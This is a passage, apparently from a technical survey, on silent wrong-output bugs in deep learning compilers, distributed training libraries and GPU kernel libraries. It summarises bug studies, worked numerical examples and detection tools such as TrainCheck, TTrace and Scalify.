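The four bugs without a fallback show how an error can become silent. When torch.compile reaches a function it cannot compile, it should leave that part of the program to ordinary Python. Here it instead dropped the function from the graph and compiled the rest. Some of the aggressive optimizations had a similar effect. One removed a call that set the random seed because nothing later in the graph used its output.

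Operator bugs often depend on unusual inputs. Of the 21 transformation bugs, 11 needed an unusual parameter or an edge-case input, and nine needed a particular sequence of operations that triggered an optimization. All 23 code generation bugs appeared when a program compiled one operation by itself, usually with extreme values or a boundary case such as an infinite entry. A model can therefore run correctly for a long time and then go wrong on one unusual batch.

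Some of the 116 bugs concern accuracy more than logic. For the function polygamma, the generated code used a general formula in a case where PyTorch normally uses a special, more stable one. One of the configuration bugs came from a setting that lets the C++ compiler GCC rearrange arithmetic for speed, which changes the rounding. PyTorch's developers had confirmed these bugs, so they evidently considered the loss of accuracy unacceptable.

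The total may also be slightly too high. When Li and colleagues later selected bugs for a test benchmark, they excluded one of the 116 because it was not a torch.compile bug.

### An in-place change to shared memory

The largest subcategory, with 25 bugs, involves operations that overwrite a tensor in place, usually one that shares memory with another tensor. For example, a slice is usually a view of part of the original tensor, not a copy, so overwriting the slice also changes the original.

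The compiler can lose this sharing or introduce it where it doesn't belong. In one case, a program made y a view of x and then replaced every entry of y with its absolute value. The entries of x should have changed as well, but the compiled program changed only y.

In another case, which Li and colleagues' own testing tool found, two tensors shared memory when they should have been separate. The program takes two tensors, x and y. In a simplified version with one row each, both start as [0, 1], and the correct calculation goes as follows:

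1. Double x, giving [0, 2].
2. Join x and y into a new tensor c, giving [0, 2, 0, 1].
3. Swap the first two entries of c, giving [2, 0, 0, 1].
4. Add x to the first two entries of c, giving [2, 0] + [0, 2] = [2, 2].

The compiled program returned [4, 0], which is [2, 0] + [2, 0]. The second row of the original example has the same pattern. The compiled program apparently kept x in the same memory as the first half of c. Sharing the memory avoids a copy and causes no error in step 2, but in step 3 the swap also changes x. Li and colleagues describe c as a view of x and y, but the correct answer depends on c being a copy.

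Li, Sha and Chen (2026), in *TensorBound*, studied a wider group of bugs in which a tensor's value loses its proper connection to its memory or to the operations that use it. They traced 149 such bugs in the frameworks PyTorch and JAX and the compilers Triton, XLA and IREE. The first wrong decision was in the compiler in 101 cases and in the runtime, which launches the kernels and manages their memory, in the other 48. Three kinds of mistake account for 103 of the 149: a missing check on whether an operation was allowed, an incorrect mapping such as a wrong offset, and lost information about how values and memory were related.

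PyTorch had a fault of the first kind in an operation that writes values to selected positions of a tensor. The compiler wrote the values in place to save memory, without checking whether another input to the operation used the same memory.

### A cached graph reused after a change

torch.compile stores each graph with guards, which are conditions that must hold before the program can reuse the graph. For instance, a guard may require a tensor to have a certain shape and data type. If any guard fails, torch.compile compiles the model again. If the guards omit a condition that matters, the program can reuse an out-of-date graph.

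*Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that doubles x in place and then returns x + y. On the first call, x and y are separate tensors of four ones. Doubling x gives [2, 2, 2, 2] and leaves y unchanged, so the function correctly returns [3, 3, 3, 3].

On the second call, x and y again contain four ones each, but part of their memory overlaps. Suppose that six cells of memory all contain 1, that x occupies cells 1 to 4 and that y occupies cells 3 to 6. The correct calculation is then:

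1. Doubling x changes cells 1 to 4 to 2.
2. y now contains [2, 2, 1, 1], because its first two cells belong to x as well.
3. x + y is [2, 2, 2, 2] + [2, 2, 1, 1] = [4, 4, 3, 3].

The compiled function returned [3, 3, 3, 3] again. The inputs had the same shapes, data types and values as before, and the guards did not detect the overlap, so the program reused code that was correct only for inputs that did not overlap.

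Ge and colleagues found 26 public reports of errors that depend on earlier calls, 21 in PyTorch, four in JAX and one in TensorFlow, and reproduced all of them. In 17 cases the compiler reused code whose conditions no longer held. In the other nine the code itself was still usable, but it ran with an old value or structure. Here are some of the consequences:

- A compiled model continued to use its old weights after the user had loaded new ones.
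- A model compiled while its parameters needed no gradients produced none when the user later turned gradients on, although its output remained correct.
- A function that should have shuffled data differently on each call repeated its first permutation.
- A JAX program returned the right solution, 1, with an empty compilation cache, but returned its starting value, 10, when a cache from an earlier run was present.

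The old-weights bug is especially awkward for anyone who tests a model and then updates it, because the compiled model can keep using the previous weights even when the new ones are correct on disk and in the framework.

Cached graphs account for only five of the 116 bugs in Li and colleagues' sample. In one, a model was meant to return the next entry of a stored list on each call. The list was 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, but the compiled model returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. A user who checked only the first four calls would have found nothing wrong. The guards may therefore fail more often than people report, because users' checks can miss the failures.

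### Why crashes dominate in TorchDynamo

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, studied only TorchDynamo, the part of torch.compile that captures the graph. They selected closed issues from June 2024 to June 2025 that had the "module: dynamo" label and a linked pull request with a fix. They then removed reports of misuse, duplicates, feature requests and performance discussions. Of the remaining 123 bugs, 88 were crashes, 28 were inconsistencies between compiled and uncompiled programs, and seven were timeouts. GPT-5 drafted the classifications, and two researchers reviewed them.

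TorchDynamo simulates a Python program one instruction at a time, using stand-ins for the real objects, and 57 of the bugs were in this simulation. Another 24 occurred where TorchDynamo has to break off the graph and return control to Python, and 23 were in its handling of side effects, which are changes to variables or objects outside the graph. The remaining 19, including six of the seven timeouts, involved guards.

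If a stand-in lacks an attribute that the real object has, the simulation usually stops with an error. One program crashed because TorchDynamo tried to get the length of an object before its contents existed. But if the stand-in has a plausible default behaviour, the program can continue. In one of the silent cases, a user had defined when two objects are equal, but TorchDynamo ignored that definition when the program tested whether they were unequal, and applied Python's built-in rule instead.

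Silent bugs make up 22.8% of this sample, little more than half their 41.3% share of high-priority torch.compile issues. Li and colleagues had 1,582 issues about torch.compile bugs before they removed those with other symptoms, and 253 of the 1,582 (16.0%) reported wrong output.

| Sample | Bugs or issues | Wrong output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, fixed bugs in three compilers | 603 | 151 | 25.0% |
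| Du and colleagues, reported bugs in five compilers | about 670 | about 79 | about 12% |
| Li and colleagues, high-priority torch.compile issues | 138 | 57 | 41.3% |
| Li and colleagues, closed issues on torch.compile bugs | 1,582 | 253 | 16.0% |
| Yuan and colleagues, fixed TorchDynamo bugs | 123 | 28 | 22.8% |

The choice of component probably explains some of the gap. Code that interprets Python has many ways to fail with an error, whereas code that calculates a memory address can easily read the wrong number and keep running. But this can't be the main reason, because TorchDynamo's share is higher than the 16.0% for the compiler as a whole.

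The priority label matters more. The 16.0% and the 41.3% come from the same researchers studying the same compiler. If reports arrived evenly over the two years, there were about 127 reports of wrong output per year, of which 57 (45%) were labelled high-priority, compared with 81 of about 665 reports of other bugs (12%). The estimate is rough because the larger sample includes only closed issues, while the high-priority sample may also include open ones. Still, it suggests that PyTorch's developers take wrong output much more seriously than the average bug. The 41.3% is good evidence of that, but it does not mean that two in five torch.compile bugs are silent.

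The other two figures depend on how the reports were filtered. The 1,582 issues include duplicates, unconfirmed reports and memory leaks. Yuan and colleagues excluded duplicates and performance discussions and required each issue to have a fix. A smaller denominator raises the share of silent bugs, and so does requiring a fix if developers fix wrong output more readily than other problems. The silent share of the torch.compile bugs that people notice is therefore plausibly around 15% to 25%.

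### The missing figure for XLA

XLA compiles models for JAX and TensorFlow, and Google uses it for its own AI chips, called TPUs. No published study appears to give the share of silent bugs among the problems that XLA users report. Du and colleagues mentioned XLA as a major compiler but did not include it in their sample.

*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 142 bugs that Google resolved in the TPU version of XLA. The bugs came from automated testing. Most were silent miscompilations, partly because the team steered its AI agents away from crashes and toward silent errors.

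The lowest-level code for the TPU's main processor had 43% of the bugs, and the rules for simplifying and rewriting the graph had 25%. Another 14% involved numerical precision and the emulation of data types, 10% the code for a specialized processor called SparseCore, and 8% custom kernels. In Shen and colleagues' sample, the largest concentration of bugs was in high-level optimization. The two samples are hard to compare, though, because one comes from fixes for all kinds of bugs and the other from a search for silent ones.

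Individual cases involve the same kinds of mistakes as those in torch.compile. In one, a program wrote a new value at position 5 of a 300-number array, giving the position as an 8-bit integer. The compiled code found the position by comparing that integer with a list of all the positions. The list also used 8-bit integers, which have only 256 different values, so position 261 appeared as 261 − 256 = 5, and the program overwrote both position 5 and position 261.

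A graph rewrite in XLA caused another error. The program converted four copies of 1.75 to integers, which truncated each to 1, then converted them back to floating point and computed their running total. The result should have been 1, 2, 3, 4, but it began 1.75, 3.5. The rewrite rule checked only that the first and last data types matched, so it skipped the integer conversion in between.

A third case was hard to find because it disappeared when inspected. The program rounded 32-bit numbers to 16 bits and subtracted the results from the originals to measure the rounding error. XLA merged these operations into one kernel, which skipped the rounding and kept every value in 32 bits. It therefore subtracted each number from itself, and all 131,072 differences came out as zero. Splitting the kernel to examine the intermediate values forced them to be stored in 16 bits, which restored the rounding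 and the correct answer.

Other studies include some XLA bugs but do not fill the gap. In *TensorBound*, Li, Sha and Chen classify 264 reports from IREE, the XLA ecosystem and the PyTorch ecosystem, and 168 of them (64%) mainly involve an incorrect result or state. However, they selected only reports about tensors and their connections to memory and operations, and the reports from PyTorch's own tracker were already labeled as silent errors.

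A comparable study of XLA would also need bug reports from outside XLA's issue tracker. By late September 2026, that tracker had 281 issues with the "bug" label, while JAX's had 3,908. Many users run XLA only through JAX and probably report problems there, so researchers would have to separate compiler bugs from JAX bugs.

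## Bugs in distributed training libraries

Libraries that spread a model over many GPUs, such as Microsoft's DeepSpeed, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and HPC-AI Tech's Colossal-AI, add another source of silent bugs, because they can combine the GPUs' results wrongly even when each GPU's own arithmetic is correct.

### How the libraries divide the work

In data parallelism, each GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes different examples. After each step, the GPUs add up their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, which leaves the same total on every GPU. Each GPU divides the total by the number of copies and applies the same update, so the copies stay identical.

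Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices inside each layer across GPUs, which then add or join their partial results. Every GPU keeps a full copy of any layer too small to be worth splitting. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers, and each group passes its output to the next.

DeepSpeed's ZeRO saves memory in data parallelism. An optimizer usually stores extra numbers for each weight, such as a running average of its gradient, and without ZeRO every GPU stores all of them. ZeRO gives each GPU a share to store and update. Its higher settings also divide the gradients and weights among the GPUs.

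Large runs combine several of these methods. The library then has to track whether the GPUs hold copies of a tensor, pieces of it or partial sums. A partial sum has the same shape as the full sum, so if the library uses one in place of the other, the program usually keeps running.

### A gradient divided by the wrong number

Suppose eight GPUs hold four copies of a model, each split across two GPUs. Consider a single weight w that starts at 0. Each copy trains on one example, and the examples have the targets 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the loss is ½(w − target)², the gradient is w − target, so the four gradients add up to −20. The library should divide this sum by four, the number of copies, but a faulty one might divide by eight, the number of GPUs. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step gives:

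correct: w = 0 − 0.1 × (−20 / 4) = 0.5

faulty: w = 0 − 0.1 × (−20 / 8) = 0.25

The best value for w is 5. After 20 steps, w is 4.4 in the correct run and 3.2 in the faulty one. The mean loss starts at 15 in both runs and falls to 2.7 in the correct run and 4.1 in the faulty one. An engineer who saw only the faulty run's loss curve would think the model was training correctly but slowly.

This bug would do little harm with some optimizers. Adam, some form of which is used to train most language models, divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a constant error factor nearly cancels out. The factor matters more if it varies from batch to batch, or if the library also clips gradients (shrinks them when their overall size exceeds a limit).

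If the library left out the all-reduce, each copy would learn only from its own example, and the four values of w would move towards 2, 4, 6 and 8. Every copy's loss would approach zero, so the faulty run would look better than the correct one, where the mean loss cannot fall below 2.5.

Libraries can also sum gradients twice. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from training DeepSeek-V4-Flash across eight tensor-parallel GPUs. Every GPU already held the full gradient for one group of small weights when the library ran another all-reduce, which multiplied that gradient by eight.

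*Training with Confidence*, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, describes another case, in which copies of the same layers on different GPUs drifted apart. For layers that were not split across GPUs, a DeepSpeed optimizer clipped the gradients on only the first GPU. If the clipping limit was 1 and the overall gradient norm was 4, the first GPU would apply a quarter of the gradient and the others would apply all of it.

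During the training of the language model BLOOM, the bug caused the copies of LayerNorm, a small layer that rescales its inputs, to slowly diverge. The loss looked normal because each GPU kept using its own copy. The differences became visible only when developers merged the parts of the model into one file. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model and found that merging the copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and 4.7% after 4,000.

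### Two studies of the same three libraries

In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks for Large Language Models*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. They took the bugs from closed issues with a "bug" label and a link to a merged pull request. The three most common symptoms were crashes, build failures and incorrect functionality. In two examples of incorrect functionality, DeepSpeed returned different predictions for the same input and random seed, and a Colossal-AI data loader repeatedly supplied the same prompts.

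Hangs were the rarest symptom in Yu and colleagues' study. They were also rare in Chen and colleagues' study of general frameworks, where they made up only 3 of 1,000 bugs. Yu and colleagues nevertheless contrast the two results, saying that crashes and hangs dominated in Chen and colleagues' study.

Most of the 308 bugs had ordinary causes, such as misused programming interfaces, incorrect implementations, configuration errors and missing checks. Yu and colleagues also identified four causes that are peculiar to distributed software:

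- Allocation errors put data in the wrong place. DeepSpeed directed most new tensors to the right GPU but overlooked two of the functions that create tensors, so theirs ended up on the CPU.
- Communication errors affect the messages between machines. When a Colossal-AI worker failed, it didn't notify the main node, which went on showing that all workers were running normally.
- Distributed tensor errors occur when code mishandles a tensor that has moved between GPUs. Megatron-LM assumed that a tensor occupied one unbroken block of memory, which was no longer true after a transfer between pipeline stages, and the program crashed.
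- Concurrency errors come from processes that interfere with each other. One Colossal-AI process cleared a store of gradients that others still needed, which could cause either a crash or wrong results.

Almost every cause could lead to crashes as well as incorrect output, so it is hard to tell from a bug's cause whether it will be silent.

Crashes, build failures, incorrect functionality and poor performance were each more than twice as common in training as in inference, and hangs occurred only in training. Training has more steps that can go wrong, but people also use these libraries mainly for training, so the figures don't show that the training code is worse.

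Only nine of the bugs came from Megatron-LM, probably in part because of Yu and colleagues' sampling rule. *TTrace* lists 11 known silent bugs from Megatron-LM and a companion library, TransformerEngine. Developers fixed six of them with direct commits instead of pull requests, so the rule would probably exclude those six.

Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, collected 849 issues from the same three libraries but used almost the opposite selection rule. They excluded issues that had linked pull requests or that developers had resolved by changing the library's code.

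| | Yu and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed | 168 | 496 |
| Megatron-LM | 9 | 48 |
| Colossal-AI | 131 | 305 |
| Total | 308 | 849 |
| Linked pull request | Required | Excluded |

Users could solve most of the remaining issues without a change to the library. They solved 37% of them by managing versions and dependencies, and 32% by adjusting distributed features, interfaces or communication. About half of the issues (423) arose in training and evaluation, a quarter in installation, 10% in inference, 9% in setting up communication between GPUs, and 6% in preparing data and models. Few of the roughly 86 inference issues concerned wrong results, with about ten involving inconsistent output.

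The 849 issues are useful evidence of what users find difficult, but we cannot calculate a rate of library bugs from them because the researchers deliberately removed the clearest examples of such bugs. Not all 849 are user mistakes, either. Ma and colleagues attribute 11% of the training and evaluation issues to flawed code or kernels, for instance. Combining the two samples would not give a rate, since neither study measured how many training runs or how much code the problems came from.

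### Rules learned from healthy runs

Both of those studies depend on users noticing a problem. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that looks for silent errors while a job runs. They began with 88 well-documented silent training errors from issue trackers, forums and company reports. User code and frameworks accounted for 32% each, mathematical operations and hardware or drivers for 12% each, and compilers for 8%.

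TrainCheck works in four steps:

1. It runs healthy example programs, such as official tutorials, and records function calls, the state of the model and the context, including the step number and each GPU's role. For tensors it stores only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the values change.
2. It proposes rules from a set of templates. One template requires two tensors to match, another requires one event to happen during another, and a third requires functions to run in a certain order.
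3. For each rule, it collects cases where the rule holds and cases where it fails, then looks for conditions that separate them. It discards the rule if it finds none.
4. It monitors a new job and reports violations of the remaining rules.

The third step makes the BLOOM bug detectable. In Jiang and colleagues' data, a rule that all weights must match across GPUs failed for 38 pairs of tensors for each pair where it held. But it always held for tensors with the same name on different tensor-parallel GPUs if the library had not marked them as split. TrainCheck learned this condition from a run on two GPUs, although BLOOM trained on 384.

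Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one iteration of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size caught only two, and tools that check tensor shapes caught one. TrainCheck missed an error that made training stop early, because it does not track ordinary Python numbers such as the planned number of steps. It also missed an error that involved only local variables and corrupted a checkpoint as it was being saved.

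Testing the model before training would have caught few of these errors. *torchtest2*, which presents a tool for such tests, classifies 15 of the 18 errors in TrainCheck's public release as ones the tool cannot detect. These 15 include bugs in distributed training, compilers and data transfers between GPUs.

The paper also reports six previously unknown errors. Users had already reported the symptoms of all six in public trackers, and TrainCheck helped find the causes. Only three are silent by the definition used here: a model that stopped learning, an incomplete checkpoint, and model parts placed on the wrong GPU. Two others made the program hang, and the last stopped it with an error message.

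TrainCheck's false alarm rate on healthy programs was below 2% when it inferred its rules from five or six example programs. This can still mean many alarms, because TrainCheck may infer thousands of rules. For the model that stopped learning, it reported 100 violations, 48 of them irrelevant.

TrainCheck also depends on the example programs it derives its rules from. Only one of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials used mixture-of-experts layers, which send each input to a few specialized parts of the network, so rules from the other 14 could not reveal a bug in that feature. The tool also interferes with torch.compile and cannot monitor what happens inside code written in lower-level languages.

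It would probably also miss the wrong division in the example above, because all copies of w would match and the optimizer would update them at the right time. Hashes can be used to detect that a weight has changed, but not that it has changed by half the correct amount.

### Comparison with a single GPU

*TTrace* takes a different approach, which would catch the wrong division. It runs one training iteration of the distributed program and one of a simpler version on a single GPU, with the same initial weights and data. It then uses the user's notes on how the library splits each tensor to reassemble the pieces, and compares the result with the single-GPU tensor. If copies that should be identical differ, it reports the conflict during reassembly.

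The two programs add numbers in different orders, so some difference is normal. The tool measures the relative difference between two tensors A and B as:

‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. To find out how much difference rounding alone can cause, it runs the single-GPU program a second time, with random changes to the input about as large as one rounding error. The difference between the two single-GPU runs shows how far the network amplifies such errors, and this gives a separate threshold for each tensor. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the expected rounding error in a transformer's outputs grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of exploding.

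A wrong tensor affects everything computed from it, so a single bug can cause differences throughout the model. To locate the bug, the tool overwrites each module's inputs with the same values in both programs. Only the faulty module's output should then differ between the two programs.

The tool detected all 11 known silent bugs and found three new ones in the latest releases of Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine. NVIDIA confirmed the three new bugs, all of which produced wrong gradients. In one, the GPUs failed to synchronize their LayerNorm weights.

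One of the known bugs affected a vocabulary that the library had split across GPUs. A faulty mask made the GPUs look up the wrong entries for some words. It took 4,000 iterations, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, for the loss to differ by 3% from the correct run's loss. The tool found the bug in 54 seconds.

The paper reports that two of the bugs caused relative differences about 100 times as large as bfloat16's basic rounding error, so the tensors were off by roughly 40% or more. Rounding alone caused differences about as large as that basic error.

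A check that compares a tensor's relative difference with rounding error could miss bugs that affect only a few elements. If one of a million entries of equal size is wrongly set to zero, the relative difference is √(1/1,000,000) = 0.001, well below the basic rounding error of about 0.004. This weakness matters because silent faults often start in a few elements, as Zhou and colleagues found at ByteDance.

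A single iteration may also be too short to reveal a bug. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM bug, the faulty clipping did not take effect until the second iteration. The comparison also requires a version of the model that fits on one GPU. Like other differential tests, it misses a fault in a kernel that both programs use.

### A reference from outside the library

Plumbline, which Wen and colleagues built at Amazon, compares training with the model's official release, including its original weights, text format and code. In September and October 2026, it found 61 problems in five models across three training frameworks. Of these, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of those were in runs that had passed a check for stable training.

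Only six of the 32 silent problems involved layers that broke under parallelism or different kernels, or when several documents shared a sequence. Eleven were in preparing the text or choosing which words to learn from, ten in saving, loading or converting the model, and four in optimizer updates. One depended on sequence length. *TTrace* would miss many of these problems because it gives both programs it compares the same data and starting weights.

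In one case, the library swapped the rows and columns of one kind of matrix in all 32 experts when it loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model. The matrices were square, so their shapes still matched. Training started with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the stability check. In another case, the optimizer stored weights in bfloat16, and 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step stayed the same. The updates were so small that they were lost to rounding, just as 256 + 1 rounds to 256 in bfloat16.

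Plumbline checks gradients by comparing one training step with the official code, allowing a difference of up to four times the measured noise. The difference reached 3.44 times the noise in steps without a known defect, so the margin for avoiding false alarms is fairly narrow. Among defective steps that failed the check, the smallest difference was 4.35 times the noise, but this is little evidence of the check's sensitivity, because only steps above four times the noise could fail.

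The 32 silent problems don't give a general rate of silent bugs either, because Wen and colleagues tested newly released models, whose new layers and formats had seen little use, and designed many of their checks to find silent errors.

### Proofs that two programs are equivalent

A proof can avoid a tolerance by treating tensors as mathematical symbols. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a plan for running a model on many GPUs is mathematically equivalent to a description of the undivided model. To keep the proof manageable, it divides the plan into stages and uses smaller tensor shapes. It verified training plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion.

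*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method called Scalify. It rewrites expressions in the graphs of the single-device and distributed programs, using rules that preserve their meaning. Scalify keeps every version it derives and groups equivalent ones together. If the outputs of both programs end up in the same group, the programs are equivalent.

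For example, one GPU might compute 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. If two GPUs each do one of the multiplications, they get 3 and 8, and an all-reduce adds them to get 11. Scalify can match the two programs using the rewrite rule that partial products add up to the full product. If the distributed program omits the all-reduce, no valid rule connects 3 or 8 with the full product, and Scalify reports where the programs stop matching.

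Scalify detected 17 of 19 reproduced bugs and found five previously unknown ones in Amazon's libraries. It can verify a Llama model with 405 billion parameters within minutes, whereas Zulkifli and colleagues write that *TrainVerify*'s method can take days on very large models. A failed proof doesn't always mean there is a bug, because Scalify can miss a valid connection between the graphs.

Zulkifli and colleagues also overstate what a successful proof shows when they argue that it rules out software bugs as the cause of a model's poor performance. The proof covers the graph, but a kernel can still compute an operation incorrectly, and a proof about exact numbers does not detect excessive rounding error. Their evaluation used inference graphs, and they suggest comparing gradients numerically to find errors in the backward pass. A proof that covers only the forward pass would miss the wrong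 division in the example above, because that mistake occurs after the GPUs compute their gradients.

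## Bugs in GPU kernels and closed-source math libraries

A proof about a model's graph assumes that every kernel computes its operation correctly. That assumption is hard to test because a library may choose among many kernels for the same operation. NVIDIA also keeps the source code of its main math libraries closed, so outsiders learn about bugs mostly from release notes.

### Why a bug may affect only one combination

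A matrix multiplication kernel divides the output into tiles, perhaps 128 by 128 entries, and gives each tile to a group of GPU threads called a thread block. Large tiles work well for large matrices but leave most of the GPU idle on small ones, so a library needs kernels with small tiles too. It also needs other kernels for different number formats and for GPU generations with different instructions. The framework passes the matrices to the library, which picks the kernel it predicts will be fastest.

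*cuBLAS batched FP32 SGEMM dispatcher picks suboptimal kernel on RTX 5090 (sm_120)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, compares the kernels that one copy of cuBLAS selected on three GPUs. On an RTX 5090, cuBLAS used the same 128-by-32 tiles for every batched multiplication the user tried. On an RTX PRO 6000, which has the same architecture, it used larger tiles for larger matrices, and on an H200 it used a mix of kernels from two families. The user reported slow performance, not wrong results, but a bug in one of those kernels would have affected only some of the three machines.

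The choice of algorithm can also change on a single machine. The release notes for *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 1* (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs) describe an experimental option that makes cuBLAS time several algorithms and keep the fastest.

If a model multiplies matrices of 20 different shapes, and people run it in three number formats on four types of GPU, there are 240 combinations to test. A developer who tests every shape in one format on one type of GPU covers 20 of them. In a chatbot service, the shapes also vary with the length of the text and the number of requests in a batch.

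Gao and colleagues describe a bug in xFormers, Meta's attention library, that appeared only on long inputs. A kernel stored the number of text positions still to process in a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold values up to 32,767. With 40,000 positions left, the stored number became 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536. No position was within this negative limit, so the kernel returned NaN ("not a number"). Some users of image generators got black pictures.

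Whether a bug appears can also depend on the software version. In FlashInfer, a library for serving language models, the routine that picks the next token sometimes returned a number far outside the vocabulary because it used one variable as both the input and the output of an operation that requires separate storage for each. A maintainer could not reproduce the error at first, because the code used that operation only with the affected user's CUDA installation.

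### Reports from seven open libraries

Gao and colleagues collected 9,099 issues filed between December 2015 and July 2026 in seven open-source projects. Three of the projects compute attention (FlashAttention, FlashInfer and xFormers), two multiply matrices (CUTLASS and DeepGEMM), one handles weights in low-precision formats (bitsandbytes), and one is a compiler (Triton). Gao and colleagues kept 3,181 closed reports of concrete failures and sampled 300 of them, in proportion to each project's number of reports.

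In 53 of the 300 issues (17.67%), an operation finished but returned wrong outputs or gradients. The researchers call this incorrect functionality, which they define much like a wrong-result bug. The share is low partly because 155 of the issues concern software that failed to install, load or compile. Incorrect functionality makes up 37% of the remaining issues. It accounts for 7 of FlashAttention's 28 issues but only 9 of the 79 from bitsandbytes, whose users mostly reported installation and loading problems.

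| Origin | Root causes, with the number of issues |
|---|---|
| Kernel library (119) | Misused interface (26), faulty logic (22), inefficient code (17), mismatched tensor layout (12), improper kernel selection (10), incorrect numerical computation (8), improper memory access (7), mismanaged resources (6), concurrency error (5), incorrect indexing (4), mismanaged state (2) |
| Compiler and build system (81) | Incorrect compiler transformation (46), build misconfiguration (35) |
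| Runtime environment (100) | Software incompatibility (76), hardware incompatibility (24) |

These counts cover issues with any symptom, and Gao and colleagues do not give separate counts for the 53. In most of the ten selection bugs, the library found no kernel for an operation it should have supported, which normally causes an error. Silent errors are more likely when the library picks a suitable kernel that is itself faulty.

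Several of the silent bugs have simple causes. A CUTLASS example program calculated its number of thread blocks from the wrong tile size. For an output of 1,024 by 1,024 entries, it launched a grid of 4 × 4 blocks instead of 8 × 4, so half the tiles had no block to compute them. In bitsandbytes, a layer kept an index from one batch and could apply it to the next. The user who found this bug had noticed that Llama 2 scored worse when evaluated during training than in a separate run afterwards.

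A bug in FlashAttention affected only training. A user had told the library to skip certain blocks of the attention matrix. The forward pass skipped them, but the library did not save the list of blocks for the backward pass, which computed gradients as if nothing had been skipped. The outputs matched the reference, and the gradients were finite but badly wrong.

Gao and colleagues conclude that developers' tests are often too weak to identify numerical errors in low-precision formats. One difficulty is finding a reliable reference to test against. In one FlashAttention report, the kernel's gradients disagreed with a 16-bit reference because the reference had lost accuracy. They matched when the user repeated the reference calculation in 32 bits. Common test inputs can also hide a fault. One masking error appeared only when the query and key sequences had different lengths.

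This conclusion is a judgment based on issue discussions rather than a measurement of test suites, and developers may run tests that they never mention in an issue. The sample probably also contains too few silent bugs, because Gao and colleagues replaced any report whose cause remained uncertain, which excludes wrong numerical results that nobody could explain.

### Numerical bugs across GPU libraries

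An earlier study, *Characterizing and Detecting CUDA Program Bugs* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), examined code changes instead of user reports. It covered up to 1,000 recent commits in each of five open CUDA projects and found 319 bugs, 217 of them in kernels. Of the kernel bugs, 141 (65%) made a test fail, the study's closest category to a wrong result. This share is much higher than Gao and colleagues' 17.67%, largely because people who fix kernel code seldom deal with installation problems.

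Most of the kernel bugs, 136, were mistakes that could occur in any program, such as a faulty range check. Another 27 involved synchronization between threads. Of those, 17 made a test pass on some runs and fail on others, 10 slowed the program down, and none crashed it.

To study bugs in closed libraries, Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues had to look at the projects that use them (*An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection*, 2025). They searched GitHub for reports from January 2020 to June 2024, examined 906 by hand, and found 397 distinct numerical bugs. They linked 229 of these to closed NVIDIA libraries such as cuBLAS and cuFFT, and 168 to open libraries such as CuPy, a GPU version of the Python library NumPy. Their list of libraries did not include cuDNN, NVIDIA's closed library of neural network operations.

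| Category | Closed libraries | Open libraries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or wrong data types and operators | 121 | 116 | 237 |
| Precision, including overflow, rounding and type conversion | 68 | 29 | 97 |
| NaN or infinite values | 33 | 15 | 48 |
| Differences between GPU models | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Numerical bugs are not always silent. Of the 397 bugs, 181 produced an error message, 179 (45%) a wrong result and 37 a slowdown. Wrong results make up 43% of the bugs linked to closed libraries and 48% of those linked to open ones. This similarity is weak evidence about the quality of NVIDIA's code, because the study included only bugs with a documented fix. A project that uses cuBLAS can fix only its own code, so many of the 229 closed-library bugs are probably mistakes in the calling program or workarounds for missing features.

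One of the wrong results comes from cuDF, a library for processing tables on GPUs. A program converted −48,938 from a 32-bit integer to a decimal with five digits after the point and got −5988.32704. Rathnasuriya and colleagues say that GPUs often substitute default values when a conversion fails, but the arithmetic fits an overflow exactly. The library stores such a decimal as an integer, multiplied by 100,000:

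−48,938 × 100,000 = −4,893,800,000

The smallest 32-bit integer is about −2.1 billion, so the product wraps around by 2³²:

−4,893,800,000 + 4,294,967,296 = −598,832,704

Dividing by 100,000 gives −5988.32704.

The researchers also built GPU-NBDetect, a tool that generates a GPU program and a CPU program for the same mathematical function. It feeds both the same numbers, alters the numbers by flipping or adding bits, and compares the results. It reported 226 bugs in 186 functions, 84 of them in NVIDIA's CUDA Math library, and developers confirmed 60.

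The figure of 226 is far too high as a count of faulty code. The tool reports a rounding bug if the two results differ by more than 0.0000001. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.00000012 apart, so any difference in that range counts as a bug. NVIDIA's developers replied that the results were "within the supported ULP range", meaning the error in the last digits was no larger than the documentation allows. This removes most or all of the 52 rounding bugs from the count.

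Even the examples the paper highlights are doubtful. One is an overflow in the hyperbolic cosine of 36,864. The result has about 16,000 digits, which is too large for any standard floating-point format, so infinity is the right answer. The tool also supports only 32-bit and 64-bit numbers and ran on GPUs from 2017, so it did not test the low-precision formats that language models use.

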